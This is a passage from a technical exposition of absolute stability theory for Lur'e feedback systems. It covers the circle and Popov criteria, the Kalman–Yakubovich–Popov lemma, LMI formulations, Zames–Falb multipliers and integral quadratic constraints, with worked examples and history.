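| 0 < k₁ < k₂ | Stays outside the disk with diameter from −1/k₁ to −1/k₂ and encircles it counterclockwise once for each unstable pole of G |
| 0 = k₁ < k₂ | Stays to the right of the vertical line through −1/k₂; G is stable |
| k₁ < 0 < k₂ | Stays inside the disk with diameter from −1/k₂ to −1/k₁; G is stable |

As k₁ falls to zero, the point −1/k₁ moves left to infinity and the disk grows into a half-plane. When k₁ is negative, the point lies on the positive real axis and the allowed region is the inside of the disk. For a constant gain h, the disk shrinks to the single point −1/h and the condition becomes the Nyquist criterion for linear feedback.

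Several people found the criterion at about the same time. Narendra and Taylor believe that E. N. Rozenvasser was first, with a proof for the sector [0, k] that used a quadratic Lyapunov function. J. J. Bongiorno proved a special case for linear systems with a time-varying gain. Narendra and R. M. Goldwyn proved the result for general sectors, also with a quadratic function, and J. Kudrewicz independently derived the same frequency condition. I. W. Sandberg and G. Zames then proved more general forms by treating the linear part as an operator on signals. Their proofs also cover pure time delays and systems spread out in space, which have no finite state vector x.

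When G is unstable, the certified sector can be very narrow. For G(s) = 4/((s − 1)(1 + s/2)(1 + s/3)), the disk used in the Siena notes certifies gains from 0.27 to 0.30. By the Routh–Hurwitz test, constant gains from 0.25 to about 0.42 stabilize the loop.

A sector bound that holds only near the origin can still establish local stability. The Siena notes take G(s) = (s + 2)/((s + 1)(s − 1)) with an actuator that saturates at ±1. For large signals the ratio φ(y)/y approaches zero, leaving the unstable linear part almost without feedback, so no global guarantee is possible. For |y| ≤ 1.85, however, the ratio lies between 0.54 and 1, and the circle criterion holds for that sector. The resulting guarantee covers initial states in a set V(x) ≤ c where |y| stays below 1.85. Since V decreases there, trajectories that start in the set remain in it and converge to the origin.

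### The small-gain test

The *small-gain test* uses only the size of φ. Suppose |φ(y)| ≤ k|y|, which is the sector [−k, k]. The disk is then centered on the origin and has radius 1/k, so the condition is

|G(jω)| < 1/k for every ω.

The same test follows from an argument about signal size, defined as the square root of the integral of the signal's square over time. The nonlinear element can increase the size by at most a factor of k, and the linear part by at most the largest value of |G(jω)|. If the product of these two factors is less than 1, a signal shrinks each time it goes around the loop. The Lyapunov proof is unchanged except that the S-procedure uses k²y² − φ² ≥ 0 in place of the sector inequality. The diagonal blocks of the LMI become PA + AᵀP + vk²CᵀC and −v, with PB off the diagonal.

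If |G(jω)| < 1/k, then Re G(jω) > −1/k, so the circle criterion for [0, k] certifies every loop that the small-gain test certifies. The converse is false. Scholl (2026), in *A Lyapunov-Based Perspective on Absolute Stability*, points out that a bound on the size of φ does not distinguish φ from −φ. The small-gain test must therefore allow for positive feedback, even when the actual loop has only negative feedback.

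Centering the sector first removes this disadvantage. We write φ(y) = ky/2 + r(y), so that |r(y)| ≤ (k/2)|y|, and move the term ky/2 into the linear part. The small-gain condition for the new loop is |G/(1 + kG/2)| < 2/k, or equivalently |kG/2| < |1 + kG/2|. This means kG/2 is closer to 0 than to −1, so its real part exceeds −1/2, which is the circle criterion, Re G > −1/k.

The choice of sector can decide whether a proof succeeds. The Siena notes compare three sectors for G(s) = 4/((1 + s)(1 + s/2)(1 + s/3)). The small-gain test, which uses a disk centered on the origin, allows gains between −0.25 and 0.25. Moving the center to 1.5 changes the range to [−0.23, 0.71], and the half-plane test allows gains from 0 to about 1.2. A saturating actuator with slope one lies in the sector [0, 1], so only the half-plane test covers it. The loop is stable for constant gains up to 2.5.

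### A worked example: G(s) = 1/(s + 1)³

Consider three first-order lags in a row, with φ feeding the last one back to the first:

ẋ₁ = −x₁ − φ(x₃), ẋ₂ = x₁ − x₂, ẋ₃ = x₂ − x₃.

Each lag contributes a factor 1/(s + 1), so G(s) = 1/(s + 1)³. Write ω = tan θ, with θ between 0 and 90 degrees. Each lag multiplies the amplitude of an oscillation by cos θ and delays it by the angle θ. Therefore

|G(jω)| = cos³θ and Re G(jω) = cos³θ · cos 3θ.

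The largest value of |G| is 1, at ω = 0, so the small-gain test guarantees stability for k < 1. The derivative of Re G with respect to θ is −3cos²θ · sin 4θ, and Re G reaches its minimum at θ = 45 degrees, where ω = 1. There cos³θ = 1/(2√2) and cos 3θ = −1/√2, so Re G = −1/4 and the circle criterion guarantees stability for k < 4. For a constant gain h, the characteristic polynomial is (s + 1)³ + h = s³ + 3s² + 3s + 1 + h. By the Routh–Hurwitz test, the loop is stable for positive h as long as 9 > 1 + h, which means h < 8.

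The small-gain limit k < 1 comes from ω = 0, where the response is strongest but the feedback directly opposes the signal, which helps stability. When k = 1, the sector [−k, k] also contains φ(y) = −y, for which the polynomial (s + 1)³ − 1 has a root at zero. The limit is therefore exact for the larger class that the small-gain test covers.

For k = 2 one can verify a solution of the LMI directly. Let

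V = x₁² + (x₁ − x₃)² + x₂² + (x₂ + x₃)² + x₃²

and take v = 2. Differentiating V, adding 4φ(x₃ − φ/2) and completing the squares gives

V̇ + 4φ(x₃ − φ/2) = −x₁² − (x₁ − x₂)² − (x₂ − x₃)² − x₃²/2 − 2(φ + x₁ − 3x₃/2)².

The right-hand side is negative unless x and φ are all zero, and the added term is nonnegative for every φ in the sector [0, 2]. This proves stability for every such φ, including φ(y) = 2tanh(y), for which the small-gain test fails.

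At k = 4 the Nyquist plot touches the line Re G = −1/4, so the matrix can only be negative semidefinite. Adding a margin to the LMI would rule this case out. Scholl keeps the weaker inequality and adds the margin to the sector condition instead, requiring φ(y)(y − φ(y)/k) to exceed an increasing function of |y|. Convergence to the equilibrium still follows. The function tanh(4y) satisfies this requirement for k = 4 because it touches the line 4y only at the origin.

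The circle criterion leaves gains between 4 and 8 undecided, and for a static φ the Popov criterion proves stability there as well.

### Nonlinearities that change with time

The Lyapunov proof uses only the relation between φ and y at each instant, and V does not contain φ. The nonlinearity may therefore depend on time as well as on y, as long as its graph stays in the sector. Narendra and Taylor stress that V̇ contains no rate of change of φ, so φ may vary arbitrarily fast and may even jump.

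This generality makes the criterion stricter than a static nonlinearity requires. For example, switching h between 1 and 4 can destabilize the oscillator ẍ + 0.1ẋ + hx = 0, although no static nonlinearity in the sector [1, 4] can. Moving the gain 1 into the linear part gives the transfer function 1/(s² + 0.1s + 1). The smallest real part of its frequency response is −1/0.21, or about −4.8, so the criterion certifies stability only for gains that vary between 1 and any number below 1.21.

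Allowing a gain to vary is useful when it depends on another part of the state. In *Nonlinear integral extension of PID control with improved convergence*, Ruderman (2024) studies a controller that holds a mass at a chosen position. The controller responds to the error y, the error's rate of change and its integral z = ∫y dt. The coefficient of z is c(1 + d·e^(−r|y|)), with r > 0, so it is largest when the error is small.

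The extra term, cd·e^(−r|y|)·z, multiplies z by a gain that depends on y. Along any trajectory, we can treat this as a time-varying gain in the sector [0, cd]. The rest of the loop has the transfer function 1/(s³ + as² + bs + c), where a and b are the coefficients for the rate and the error. For the values in Ruderman's simulations, a = 60, b = 1,100 and c = 3,000, the circle criterion holds for d up to about 8.9. He simulates d = 1, 2 and 3, all well inside this range. If the extra gain were constant, the loop would remain stable up to d = 21.

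### Several nonlinearities

With m nonlinearities, each output φᵢ depends on its own input yᵢ and lies in a sector [0, kᵢ]. Each one satisfies φᵢ(yᵢ − φᵢ/kᵢ) ≥ 0, and the S-procedure adds each inequality with its own weight vᵢ. Let Γ be the diagonal matrix of the weights and K the diagonal matrix of the limits kᵢ. The matrix that must be negative definite is

```
PA + AᵀP     PB + CᵀΓ
BᵀP + ΓC     −2ΓK⁻¹
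```

For a Hopfield network whose state is measured from an equilibrium, A = −D, B = W and C = I, and each kᵢ is the largest slope of the i-th activation function.

With a single nonlinearity the size of the weight is arbitrary, but with several their ratios can decide the outcome. Suppose that neuron 2 drives neuron 1 through a connection of strength 4 and nothing acts on neuron 2:

ẋ₁ = −x₁ + 4φ(x₂), ẋ₂ = −x₂,

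with φ in the sector [0, 1]. This network is plainly stable, since x₂ decays on its own and x₁ follows. Equal weights nevertheless fail for every P. To see this, take φ₁ = 2 and φ₂ = 1, with x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 0. For these values the right-hand sides of both equations are zero, so V̇ = 0 whatever P is. The added terms sum to 8v₁ − 2v₂, which is negative only if v₂ > 4v₁. The weights v₁ = 1 and v₂ = 8 satisfy this condition, and V = x₁² + 7x₂² then solves the LMI.

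With several nonlinearities, the Nyquist plot no longer gives a simple picture, and the weights are hard to choose by hand. Boyd and colleagues note that earlier solutions required the user to supply an arbitrary scaling matrix. Pyatnitskii and Skorodinskii's convex formulation of 1982 removed this difficulty. For a network of 20 neurons, a solver computes 230 numbers, of which 210 are in P and 20 are weights.

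With several constraints, the S-procedure gives a sufficient condition that may not be necessary. For a quadratic V, one can get an exact condition by working directly with the gains hᵢ = φᵢ/yᵢ. At a fixed x, V̇ changes linearly with each gain, so its largest value occurs when every gain is either 0 or kᵢ. It is enough to check P for all 2ᵐ combinations of these extremes, but for 20 neurons there are 1,048,576 combinations. According to Boyd and colleagues, L. B. Rapoport found an exact method for Lur'e–Postnikov functions in the late 1980s, but the number of LMIs it requires also grows exponentially with the number of nonlinearities.

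## The Popov criterion and the Kalman–Yakubovich–Popov lemma

The circle criterion applies one quadratic function to every φ in the sector. The function that Lur'e and Postnikov had used in 1944 is more flexible because it contains φ itself:

V(x) = xᵀPx + 2λ∫₀^y φ(σ)dσ, with y = Cx and λ ≥ 0.

If φ lies in the sector [0, k], then φ(σ) never has the opposite sign to σ, so the integral is never negative. V is therefore positive and unbounded whenever P is positive definite. Boyd and colleagues describe P and λ as a recipe because the same pair gives a V for each φ in the class. For a linear φ(y) = hy, the integral is hy²/2 and V becomes xᵀ(P + λhCᵀC)x, a different quadratic function for each gain h. The energy ẋ²/2 + ∫φ of the oscillator ẍ + 0.1ẋ + φ(x) = 0 has the same form as V.

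### When the integral has a usable derivative

By the chain rule, the integral of φ from 0 to y changes at the rate φ(y)ẏ, provided φ does not depend on time. Otherwise the derivative has a second term, the integral of ∂φ/∂t from 0 to y, which the sector bound does not limit. In the oscillator with switching gains, for example, the stiffness h jumps from 1 to 4 at the turning point x = 1, where the mass is at rest, so the energy hx²/2 jumps from 1/2 to 2 although the mass has not moved.

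The linear part must also have no *direct feedthrough*, meaning that φ affects y only through the state. With feedthrough, y = Cx + Dφ(y), and ẏ contains the term Dφ′(y)ẏ. A sector bound does not limit the slope of φ, so it does not bound this term. Richardson notes that requiring D = 0 is a real limitation for loops that contain a feedforward neural network.

Some later criteria relax the first requirement. In *On one extension of Popov's frequency criterion to nonstationary nonlinearities*, Leonov (1980) derived a frequency condition for nonlinearities that vary with time inside a sector.

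### The enlarged matrix inequality

With ẏ = C(Ax + Bφ), the derivative of V is

V̇ = xᵀ(PA + AᵀP)x + 2xᵀPBφ + 2λφC(Ax + Bφ).

This is still a quadratic form in the pair (x, φ), so the S-procedure works as before. Adding the sector term 2vφ(y − φ/k), with v ≥ 0, gives a quadratic form with the matrix

```
PA + AᵀP              PB + λAᵀCᵀ + vCᵀ
BᵀP + λCA + vC        2λCB − 2v/k
```

If this matrix is negative definite for some P, λ and v, the loop is stable for every static φ in the sector. The condition is linear in the three unknowns, so it is again an LMI. Setting λ = 0 gives the LMI of the circle criterion, so any loop that passes the circle criterion also passes this test. Boyd and colleagues add that, with one nonlinearity, a function of this type can prove stability of the whole class only if the LMI is feasible.

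Later work that Richardson cites also allows negative λ, and the LMI still keeps V positive. For φ(y) = hy with 0 ≤ h ≤ k, write V = xᵀP_h x, where P_h = P + λhCᵀC. The LMI makes V decrease along ẋ = (A + hBC)x, so its derivative 2xᵀP_h(A + hBC)x is negative for every nonzero x. P_h cannot be singular, because P_h x = 0 for a nonzero x would make the derivative zero. Since P_h is positive definite at h = 0 and changes continuously with h, it is also positive definite at h = k. When λ is negative, V is smallest for the steepest φ in the sector, φ(y) = ky, so V ≥ xᵀP_k x for every φ in the sector.

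### Popov's frequency condition

Vasile Popov, working in Romania, approached the same problem without a Lyapunov function. The bibliography of *Popov's Method and its Subsequent Development* lists two of his 1959 papers in Romanian, one on stability criteria based on the Laplace transform. A paper in Russian followed in 1961. According to Liberzon, the criterion prompted many papers that extended or modified it.

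For a Hurwitz matrix A, *Popov's criterion* guarantees absolute stability for static φ in the sector [0, k] if some number q ≥ 0 satisfies

Re[(1 + jωq)G(jω)] > −1/k for every ω,

including the limit as ω goes to infinity. The choice q = 0 gives the circle criterion. In the version that Kalman quotes from the 1961 paper, the linear part also contains an integrator and the sector has no upper limit, so the right-hand side is zero.

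A proof by frequency methods starts from the signal z = y + qẏ. Over the time from 0 to T,

∫φ(z − φ/k)dt = ∫φ(y − φ/k)dt + q∫φẏ dt.

The first integral on the right is nonnegative by the sector bound. The second is the change in the area under φ between 0 and y. This area is never negative, so it cannot fall by more than its initial value. The left-hand side therefore has a lower bound that does not depend on T.

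Apart from a decaying transient, z is also the response of the linear system −(1 + qs)G to φ. Parseval's theorem, which rewrites the integral of a product of two signals in terms of their frequency components, turns the left-hand side into a weighted sum of the values −Re[(1 + jωq)G(jω)] − 1/k. Popov's condition keeps all of these values below some negative number, and the weights add up to ∫φ²dt. If ∫φ²dt grew without limit, the left-hand side would fall below its lower bound. So ∫φ²dt is finite, and the state of a stable linear system with such an input tends to zero.

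The factor 1 + jωq advances the phase of G by an angle between 0 and 90 degrees. For a sector with no upper limit, Popov's criterion therefore allows the lag of G to approach 180 degrees at high frequencies, instead of the circle criterion's 90. This is what the lightly damped oscillator needs. With the gain 1 moved into the linear part, G(s) = 1/(s² + 0.1s + 1), and for q = 10

Re[(1 + 10jω)G(jω)] = 1/|1 − ω² + 0.1jω|²,

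which is positive at every frequency. The oscillator is therefore stable for every static φ in the sector [1, k], however large k is. The circle criterion certified only limits below 1.21.

Engineers could check the condition with a ruler. Since

Re[(1 + jωq)G] = Re G − qω Im G,

they drew a modified Nyquist plot, now called the *Popov plot*, with Re G(jω) on the horizontal axis and ω Im G(jω) on the vertical axis. The condition holds if the whole curve lies to the right of some straight line that passes through −1/k on the horizontal axis and has slope 1/q. For q = 0 the line is vertical, as in the circle criterion. Tilting it can bring the point −1/k closer to the origin, which means a larger k.

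### The verdict on 1/(s + 1)³

For three first-order lags in series, the circle criterion guaranteed stability for k < 4, while the loop is stable for constant gains up to 8. The Popov plot of G(s) = 1/(s + 1)³ starts at (1, 0) for ω = 0 and passes through (−1/4, −1/4) at ω = 1. It crosses the horizontal axis at −1/8, where ω = √3, and then approaches the origin from above. A vertical line with the plot on its right must cross the axis to the left of −1/4, but a line of slope 1 can cross as far right as −1/8, where it touches the curve.

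The same result follows from algebra. With w = ω²,

Re[(1 + jωq)G(jω)] = (1 − 3w + 3qw − qw²)/(1 + w)³.

To test k = 8, require this to be at least −1/8 and multiply by 8(1 + w)³:

8(1 − 3w + 3qw − qw²) + (1 + w)³ ≥ 0.

At w = 3 the left-hand side is zero for every q. It can stay nonnegative on both sides of that point only if its slope there is zero too, which requires q = 1. With q = 1 it factors:

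(w − 3)²(w + 1) ≥ 0.

This is true for every w ≥ 0, so the strict condition holds for every k < 8, and Popov's criterion certifies the whole range of positive gains for which the linear loop is stable. No test could do better, because at gain 8 the linear loop oscillates forever at the frequency √3. The certified range depends on q, and reaches only about 6.6 for q = 1/2 and about 6.4 for q = 2.

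Aizerman's conjecture is therefore true for this loop, although it fails for some other third-order loops. In general Popov's condition is sufficient but not necessary, as Yakubovich showed with a counterexample in 1967.

### The lemma that joined the two methods

By 1961 there were two ways to prove absolute stability. One was to look for P and λ, which by hand was practical only for small systems. The other was to draw a plot, which worked for a linear part of any order. Popov had studied whether his condition always implies the existence of a Lyapunov function but had not settled the question. Yakubovich in 1962 and Kalman in 1963 established the connection through what is now called the *Kalman–Yakubovich–Popov lemma*.

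In Kalman's version, A is Hurwitz, B is a single column, and the pair (A, B) is *controllable*, meaning that a suitable input can steer the state from the origin to any other point. Take any vector c and any number γ ≥ 0. Then a symmetric matrix P and a vector r that satisfy

AᵀP + PA = −rrᵀ, PB − c = √γ r

exist if and only if

γ + 2Re[cᵀ(jωI − A)⁻¹B] ≥ 0 for every ω.

The two equations are a compact way of writing an identity that holds along ẋ = Ax + Bφ for any signal φ:

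d/dt(xᵀPx) − 2cᵀxφ − γφ² = −(rᵀx − √γ φ)².

We apply the lemma to the enlarged LMI by setting c = −(λAᵀCᵀ + vCᵀ) and γ = 2v/k − 2λCB. The left-hand side of the identity is then V̇ plus the sector term, and the frequency inequality becomes the non-strict form of Popov's condition (≥ instead of >) with q = λ/v.

If P exists, the frequency inequality must hold. When the input to the linear part is φ = cos ωt, the state settles into a periodic motion. The quantity xᵀPx then returns to the same value after each period, so its derivative averages to zero and P drops out of the averaged identity. Therefore 2cᵀxφ + γφ² has a nonnegative average, which is half the left-hand side of the frequency inequality.

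For the converse, Kalman constructed P in four steps.

1. Put the frequency expression over the common denominator |a(jω)|², where a(s) = det(sI − A). The numerator is a polynomial in ω² that is never negative.
2. Because of this, its roots pair up in such a way that it equals |θ(jω)|² for some polynomial θ with real coefficients.
3. Choose r so that rᵀ(sI − A)⁻¹B = √γ − θ(s)/a(s). Controllability guarantees that such an r exists.
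4. Solve the Lyapunov equation AᵀP + PA = −rrᵀ for P, which is possible because A is Hurwitz. The second equation of the lemma then holds as well.

The three lags show the procedure at work. For k = 8 and λ = v = 1, γ = 1/4 and the frequency expression is (w − 3)²/(4(1 + w)²), after a common factor of 1 + w cancels. This is the squared magnitude of (s² + 3)/(2(s + 1)²) at s = jω. Subtracting that function from √γ = 1/2 leaves

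(s − 1)/(s + 1)² = 1/(s + 1) − 2/(s + 1)².

The responses of x₁ and x₂ to φ are −1/(s + 1) and −1/(s + 1)², so r = (−1, 2, 0). The Lyapunov equation then gives xᵀPx = x₁²/2 + 2x₂², and the full function is

V = x₁²/2 + 2x₂² + 2∫φ,

with the integral running from 0 to x₃. Differentiating it along the loop gives

V̇ = −(x₁ − 2x₂ + φ/2)² − 2φ(x₃ − φ/8).

Both terms are zero or negative for every static φ in the sector [0, 8]. If φ stays in a smaller sector [0, k] with k < 8, adding a small positive definite quadratic form to V makes its derivative negative for every nonzero x, which proves global asymptotic stability. In this example, a frequency-response plot led to a short Lyapunov function that is easy to check.

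The lemma requires controllability. If B = 0 and γ = 0, the frequency inequality becomes 0 ≥ 0, but the equation PB − c = 0 has no solution unless c = 0. If the frequency inequality is strict, including in the limit of high frequencies, a P that makes the LMI strict exists even without controllability. Yakubovich's version covered the strict inequality, and Kalman extended it to the nonstrict one. Both papers dealt with a single input. In 1964 Gantmacher and Yakubovich, and independently Popov, extended the lemma to several inputs.

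Kalman used the lemma to solve the problem he had named after Lur'e. For the loop with an integrator and a sector without an upper limit, he proved that a Lyapunov function made of a quadratic form plus a multiple of the integral of φ can establish stability for the entire class if and only if Popov's condition holds, with the factor 1 + jωq replaced by a + jωb for constants a, b ≥ 0 that are not both zero. If a loop of this kind fails the frequency test, no choice of P in such a function can establish stability for the class. Narendra and Taylor called the frequency-domain and Lyapunov approaches "seemingly disparate", but this connection allowed them to present most of the frequency criteria using Lyapunov's method alone.

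Scholl considers the frequency-based approaches more far-reaching, but counts regional results as a key advantage of Lyapunov functions. The lemma also has applications outside stability theory, including optimal control and the modeling of random processes (Gusev, *A Generalization and a New Proof of the Kalman-Yakubovich-Popov Lemma*). It is closely related to the S-procedure. Gusev and Likhtarnikov (2006), in *Kalman-Popov-Yakubovich lemma and the S-procedure*, review proofs that derive the lemma from the theorem that the S-procedure is lossless.

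### From plots to semidefinite programs

In the 1960s engineers mainly used the lemma to replace matrix inequalities with plots. According to Boyd and colleagues, by 1970 researchers also knew how to solve the same LMIs through an *algebraic Riccati equation*, a quadratic equation for the matrix P. To do this, one forms a matrix twice the size of A from the problem data. Under some technical conditions, the LMI has a solution exactly when this matrix has no purely imaginary eigenvalues, and its eigenvectors then give P. This single calculation covers all frequencies, while a plot shows only those one has computed.

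In a 1971 paper on optimal control, J. C. Willems, who coined the term "linear matrix inequality" (LMI), wrote that the LMI's "basic importance" seemed "largely unappreciated" and wondered whether it could be used in computer algorithms. In 1982 Pyatnitskii and Skorodinskii used it this way for the Lur'e problem, with the *ellipsoid algorithm*, which encloses the possible solutions in an ellipsoid and shrinks it step by step. That algorithm has a guaranteed running time but is slow in practice. In 1984 Narendra Karmarkar published an interior-point method for linear programs that had a guaranteed running time and was also fast in practice, and in 1988 Yurii Nesterov and Arkadii Nemirovskii extended such methods to LMIs.

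These solvers changed which control problems counted as solved. In *Control System Analysis and Synthesis via Linear Matrix Inequalities*, Boyd, Balakrishnan and colleagues reported that many LMI problems take about as long to solve as the same number of Lyapunov or Riccati equations. In their 1994 book, Boyd and colleagues considered a control problem solved once they had reduced it to a standard LMI problem, even without a formula or plot.

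The difference is greatest with several nonlinearities. Popov's condition then becomes an inequality between m × m complex matrices at every frequency, and one also has to choose a weight λᵢ and a weight vᵢ for each nonlinearity. The LMI barely changes. With Λ and Γ the diagonal matrices of these weights and K that of the sector limits, it requires

```
PA + AᵀP              PB + AᵀCᵀΛ + CᵀΓ
BᵀP + ΛCA + ΓC        ΛCB + BᵀCᵀΛ − 2ΓK⁻¹
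```

to be negative definite. The solver finds P and all the weights together. For 20 nonlinearities and 20 states it computes 250 numbers, 20 more than for the circle criterion. As with the circle criterion, the S-procedure may lose something when there are several constraints.

The extra weights can matter a great deal. Take two lags that act on each other with opposite signs:

ẋ₁ = −x₁ − aφ(x₂), ẋ₂ = −x₂ + aφ(x₁),

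with φ in the sector [0, 1]. With Λ = 0, the LMI has a solution only for |a| < 2. With Λ = Γ = I and P = pI, the matrix is negative definite whenever pa² < 4, so a small enough p proves stability for any a. For a = 10, p = 0.02 is small enough. The reason is that the sum of the two integrals of φ changes at the rate −x₁φ(x₁) − x₂φ(x₂), because the terms containing a cancel. In the 1990s researchers used sums of integrals of this kind to prove that neural networks settle.

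## Multipliers for slope-restricted nonlinearities and the search for an exact test

The circle and Popov criteria use only a sector bound on φ. Most activation functions also satisfy a slope restriction, which excludes many of the curves in the sector. In the 1960s R. O'Shea, G. Zames and P. L. Falb used this restriction to derive a much less conservative frequency test. For decades no one found a stronger test for these nonlinearities, and the control theorist Joaquin Carrasco conjectured that the test is exact in discrete time. The conjecture was shown to be false in July 2026.

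### A filter and its inverse

For a sector with no upper limit, the passivity argument behind the circle criterion works only if G never leads or lags by 90 degrees or more. Turner (2021), in *Zames-Falb Multipliers*, describes the remedy that engineers favored in the 1960s and 1970s. They inserted a filter M, the *multiplier*, after the linear part and its inverse M⁻¹ in front of φ. The two filters cancel, so φ still receives y and the loop behaves as before. But one can now apply the passivity argument to a different pair of elements. The linear one is MG, and the nonlinear one has the input My and the output φ(y). The loop is stable if MG is strictly passive and

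∫φ(y)·(My)dt ≥ 0

for every φ in the class. The first condition is easier to meet than before, since one can choose M to correct the phase of G. The second limits that choice.

The circle criterion for a sector with no upper limit uses the multiplier M = 1, and Popov's criterion uses M = 1 + qs. For q > 0, Popov's multiplier advances the phase at every frequency, but some loops need an advance at one frequency and a delay at another.

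### Why monotonicity is enough

An *O'Shea–Zames–Falb multiplier* has the form M = 1 − H, where H is a filter whose response h(t) to a brief unit pulse is never negative and has a total area of at most 1. Written out,

(My)(t) = y(t) − ∫h(τ)y(t − τ)dτ.

So M subtracts from y a weighted combination of y's values at other times, with a total weight of at most 1. These times may lie in the future. No one could build a filter that uses future values, but M appears only in the proof. Turner credits O'Shea with the idea, although O'Shea did not quite work out the mathematics. Zames and Falb published a rigorous version in 1968, and J. C. Willems and R. W. Brockett developed one for discrete time.

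The proof needs φ to be *monotone*, meaning that it never decreases. Its integral F(y) = ∫₀^y φ(σ)dσ is then a convex function, and a convex function lies above its tangents. For any two numbers a and b, therefore,

(a − b)φ(a) ≥ F(a) − F(b).

Put a = y(t) and b = y(t − τ) and integrate over all time. The right-hand side vanishes, because shifting a signal in time does not change the integral of F(y). This leaves

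∫y(t)φ(y(t))dt ≥ ∫y(t − τ)φ(y(t))dt for every shift τ.

In discrete time this is the rearrangement inequality: the sum of products of two lists is largest when both are in the same order. If y takes the values 1, 2, 3 and φ(y) = y³, the products add up to 1 + 16 + 81 = 98. Pairing each cube with the next value of y, and the last cube with the first value, gives 2 + 24 + 27 = 53. A sector bound does not guarantee that the original pairing gives the larger sum. If φ(1) = 1 and φ(2) = 0.2, and y alternates between 1 and 2, the original pairing gives 1.4 and the shifted one 2.2.

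Multiplying the inequality by h(τ) and integrating over τ gives

∫φ(y)(My)dt ≥ (1 − ∫h(τ)dτ)·∫yφ(y)dt ≥ 0,

which is the condition on φ. If φ is odd, h may also take negative values as long as the area under |h| is at most 1. The function tanh is odd, but shifting a network's equilibrium to the origin replaces it with tanh(z + x̄) − tanh(x̄), which is not odd unless x̄ = 0. A proof that is to cover every constant input therefore cannot use the larger class of multipliers.

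For slopes in [0, k], one replaces y with y − φ(y)/k. As y increases, neither this quantity nor φ(y) decreases, so the argument for monotone functions still applies. The test becomes

Re[M(jω)(G(jω) + 1/k)] > 0 for every ω,

with a small margin. Setting M = 1 gives the circle criterion for the sector [0, k]. Popov's factor is a limiting case. The filter (1 + qs)/(1 + εs), with 0 < ε < q, is a positive constant times 1 − H, where h(t) is a decaying exponential with area 1 − ε/q. As ε shrinks, the filter approaches 1 + qs. For slope-restricted φ, the new test therefore covers every loop that passes either of the older ones.

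### Integral quadratic constraints

In *System Analysis via Integral Quadratic Constraints*, Megretski and Rantzer (1997) used *integral quadratic constraints* (IQCs) to put these tests into a common form. Let ŷ(jω) and φ̂(jω) be the Fourier transforms of a component's input y and output φ(y), and let Π(jω) be a 2 × 2 matrix equal to its conjugate transpose. The component satisfies the IQC defined by Π if the quadratic form of Π in the pair (ŷ, φ̂), integrated over all frequencies ω, is nonnegative for every input of finite energy. In the table, M̄ is the complex conjugate of M(jω).

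| Known bound on φ | First row of Π | Second row of Π |
|---|---|---|
| Output at most k times the input in size | k², 0 | 0, −1 |
| Sector [0, k] | 0, k | k, −2 |
| Slopes in [0, k] | 0, kM̄ | kM, −M − M̄ |

In the loop, ŷ = −Gφ̂ apart from outside signals. The stability test requires the quadratic form of Π in the pair (−G, 1) to stay below a fixed negative number at every frequency. Applied to the rows of the table, this test becomes the small-gain test, the circle criterion and the O'Shea–Zames–Falb test.

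The proof scales φ by a number τ that rises from 0 to 1. At τ = 0 there is no feedback, so the loop is stable. The frequency inequality then bounds the signals by the same multiple of the outside disturbance for every τ, so stability carries over to τ = 1. This argument requires that, at every intermediate τ, the loop has a solution and τφ satisfies the IQC. All the bounds in the table still hold for τφ.

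According to KTH's *Integral quadratic constraints*, V. A. Yakubovich introduced the notion of an integral quadratic constraint (IQC) in the 1960s. IQCs are useful in practice because a φ that satisfies several of them also satisfies their sum with nonnegative weights, as in the S-procedure. Richardson notes that a loop may also contain delays, time-varying coefficients or uncertain linear dynamics, and that one can combine an IQC for each into a single test. The Kalman–Yakubovich–Popov lemma then turns the frequency inequality into an LMI.

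The difficult part is choosing M, which must satisfy both the frequency condition and the limit on the area under h. Turner writes that in the most common method, the user fixes the poles of H in advance. For H(s) = c/(s + a) with c and a positive, the area is exactly c/a, but a bad choice of a can make the test fail. Other methods let the solver choose the poles and replace the area with an upper bound, which can be extremely conservative. The search also requires a lot of computation when there are many nonlinearities. For 20 states and 20 neurons, a formula in Richardson's comparison gives 1,490 unknowns for one multiplier test, compared with 250 for the Popov LMI.

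### Exactness of the older tests

A test is *exact* if every loop that fails it is unstable for some nonlinearity in the class, so exactness depends on the class. Kharitenko (2026), in *Existence of Stable Lur'e Systems for Which the O'Shea-Zames-Falb Stability Test Fails*, lists the circle criterion as necessary for sector-bounded nonlinearities that may vary with time. This is correct if the sector inequality only has to hold on average over time, so that the feedback element may have memory. For example, in the loop with G(s) = 1/(s + 1)³, the criterion certifies stability for k < 4. The loop oscillates forever as y = cos t when the element's output is φ = 2y(t) + 2y(t − π/2). This element satisfies the averaged inequality for k = 4 because the product φ(y − φ/k) equals y(t)² − y(t − π/2)², whose integral over all time is zero.

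If the gain must lie in the sector at every instant, the circle criterion is no longer exact. For the oscillator ẍ + 0.1ẋ + h(t)x = 0, with h varying between 1 and some upper limit, the criterion guarantees stability for limits up to 1.21. But even the worst switching between the two extreme gains cannot sustain an oscillation until the limit reaches about 1.34. In 1970 E. S. Pyatnitskii (also spelled Pyatnitsky) found exact conditions for time-varying nonlinearities by looking for the worst possible variation of the gain. According to Liberzon, Pyatnitskii's result reduces the problem to the stability of one piecewise-linear system with twice as many states.

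For static nonlinearities, many researchers expected Popov's criterion to be exact or nearly so. In his preface to the Russian translation of a book by Solomon Lefschetz, M. A. Aizerman wrote that everyone in the field was sure the exact conditions "lie somewhere very close". In 1967 Yakubovich gave a counterexample showing that the criterion is not exact. In 1973 Pyatnitskii used his variational method to construct a sixth-order system for which the criterion cannot identify the full range of absolute stability.

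### Carrasco's conjecture

In discrete time, a multiplier has the form M(z) = 1 − Σhᵢz⁻ⁱ, where the weights hᵢ are nonnegative and sum to at most 1. Both conditions on M are linear in the weights, which makes the search easier. Signal-processing researchers rediscovered the test while looking for unwanted oscillations in digital filters.

Carrasco conjectured that a suitable multiplier exists if a discrete-time loop is stable for every bounded monotone φ, with the same bound on its response for all of them. *Duality bounds for discrete-time Zames-Falb multipliers* points out that no one would need another stability criterion if this conjecture were true.

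Su, Seiler and colleagues came close to proving necessity in *On the Necessity and Sufficiency of Discrete-Time O'Shea-Zames-Falb Multipliers* (2021). They showed that multipliers with time-varying weights describe monotone nonlinearities exactly, in that two finite-energy signals satisfy all the resulting inequalities only if they are in the same order. They also showed that a time-invariant multiplier can always replace a time-varying one when the linear part is time-invariant. To connect these two results, the proof needs a lossless S-procedure. For signals over infinite time, the S-procedure can be lossless even with several constraints, because one can place two signals so far apart in time that their contributions add. But the known theorem covers only finitely many constraints, and monotonicity requires infinitely many, so they proved necessity only for a larger class of input–output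 pairs, which need satisfy only finitely many of the constraints.

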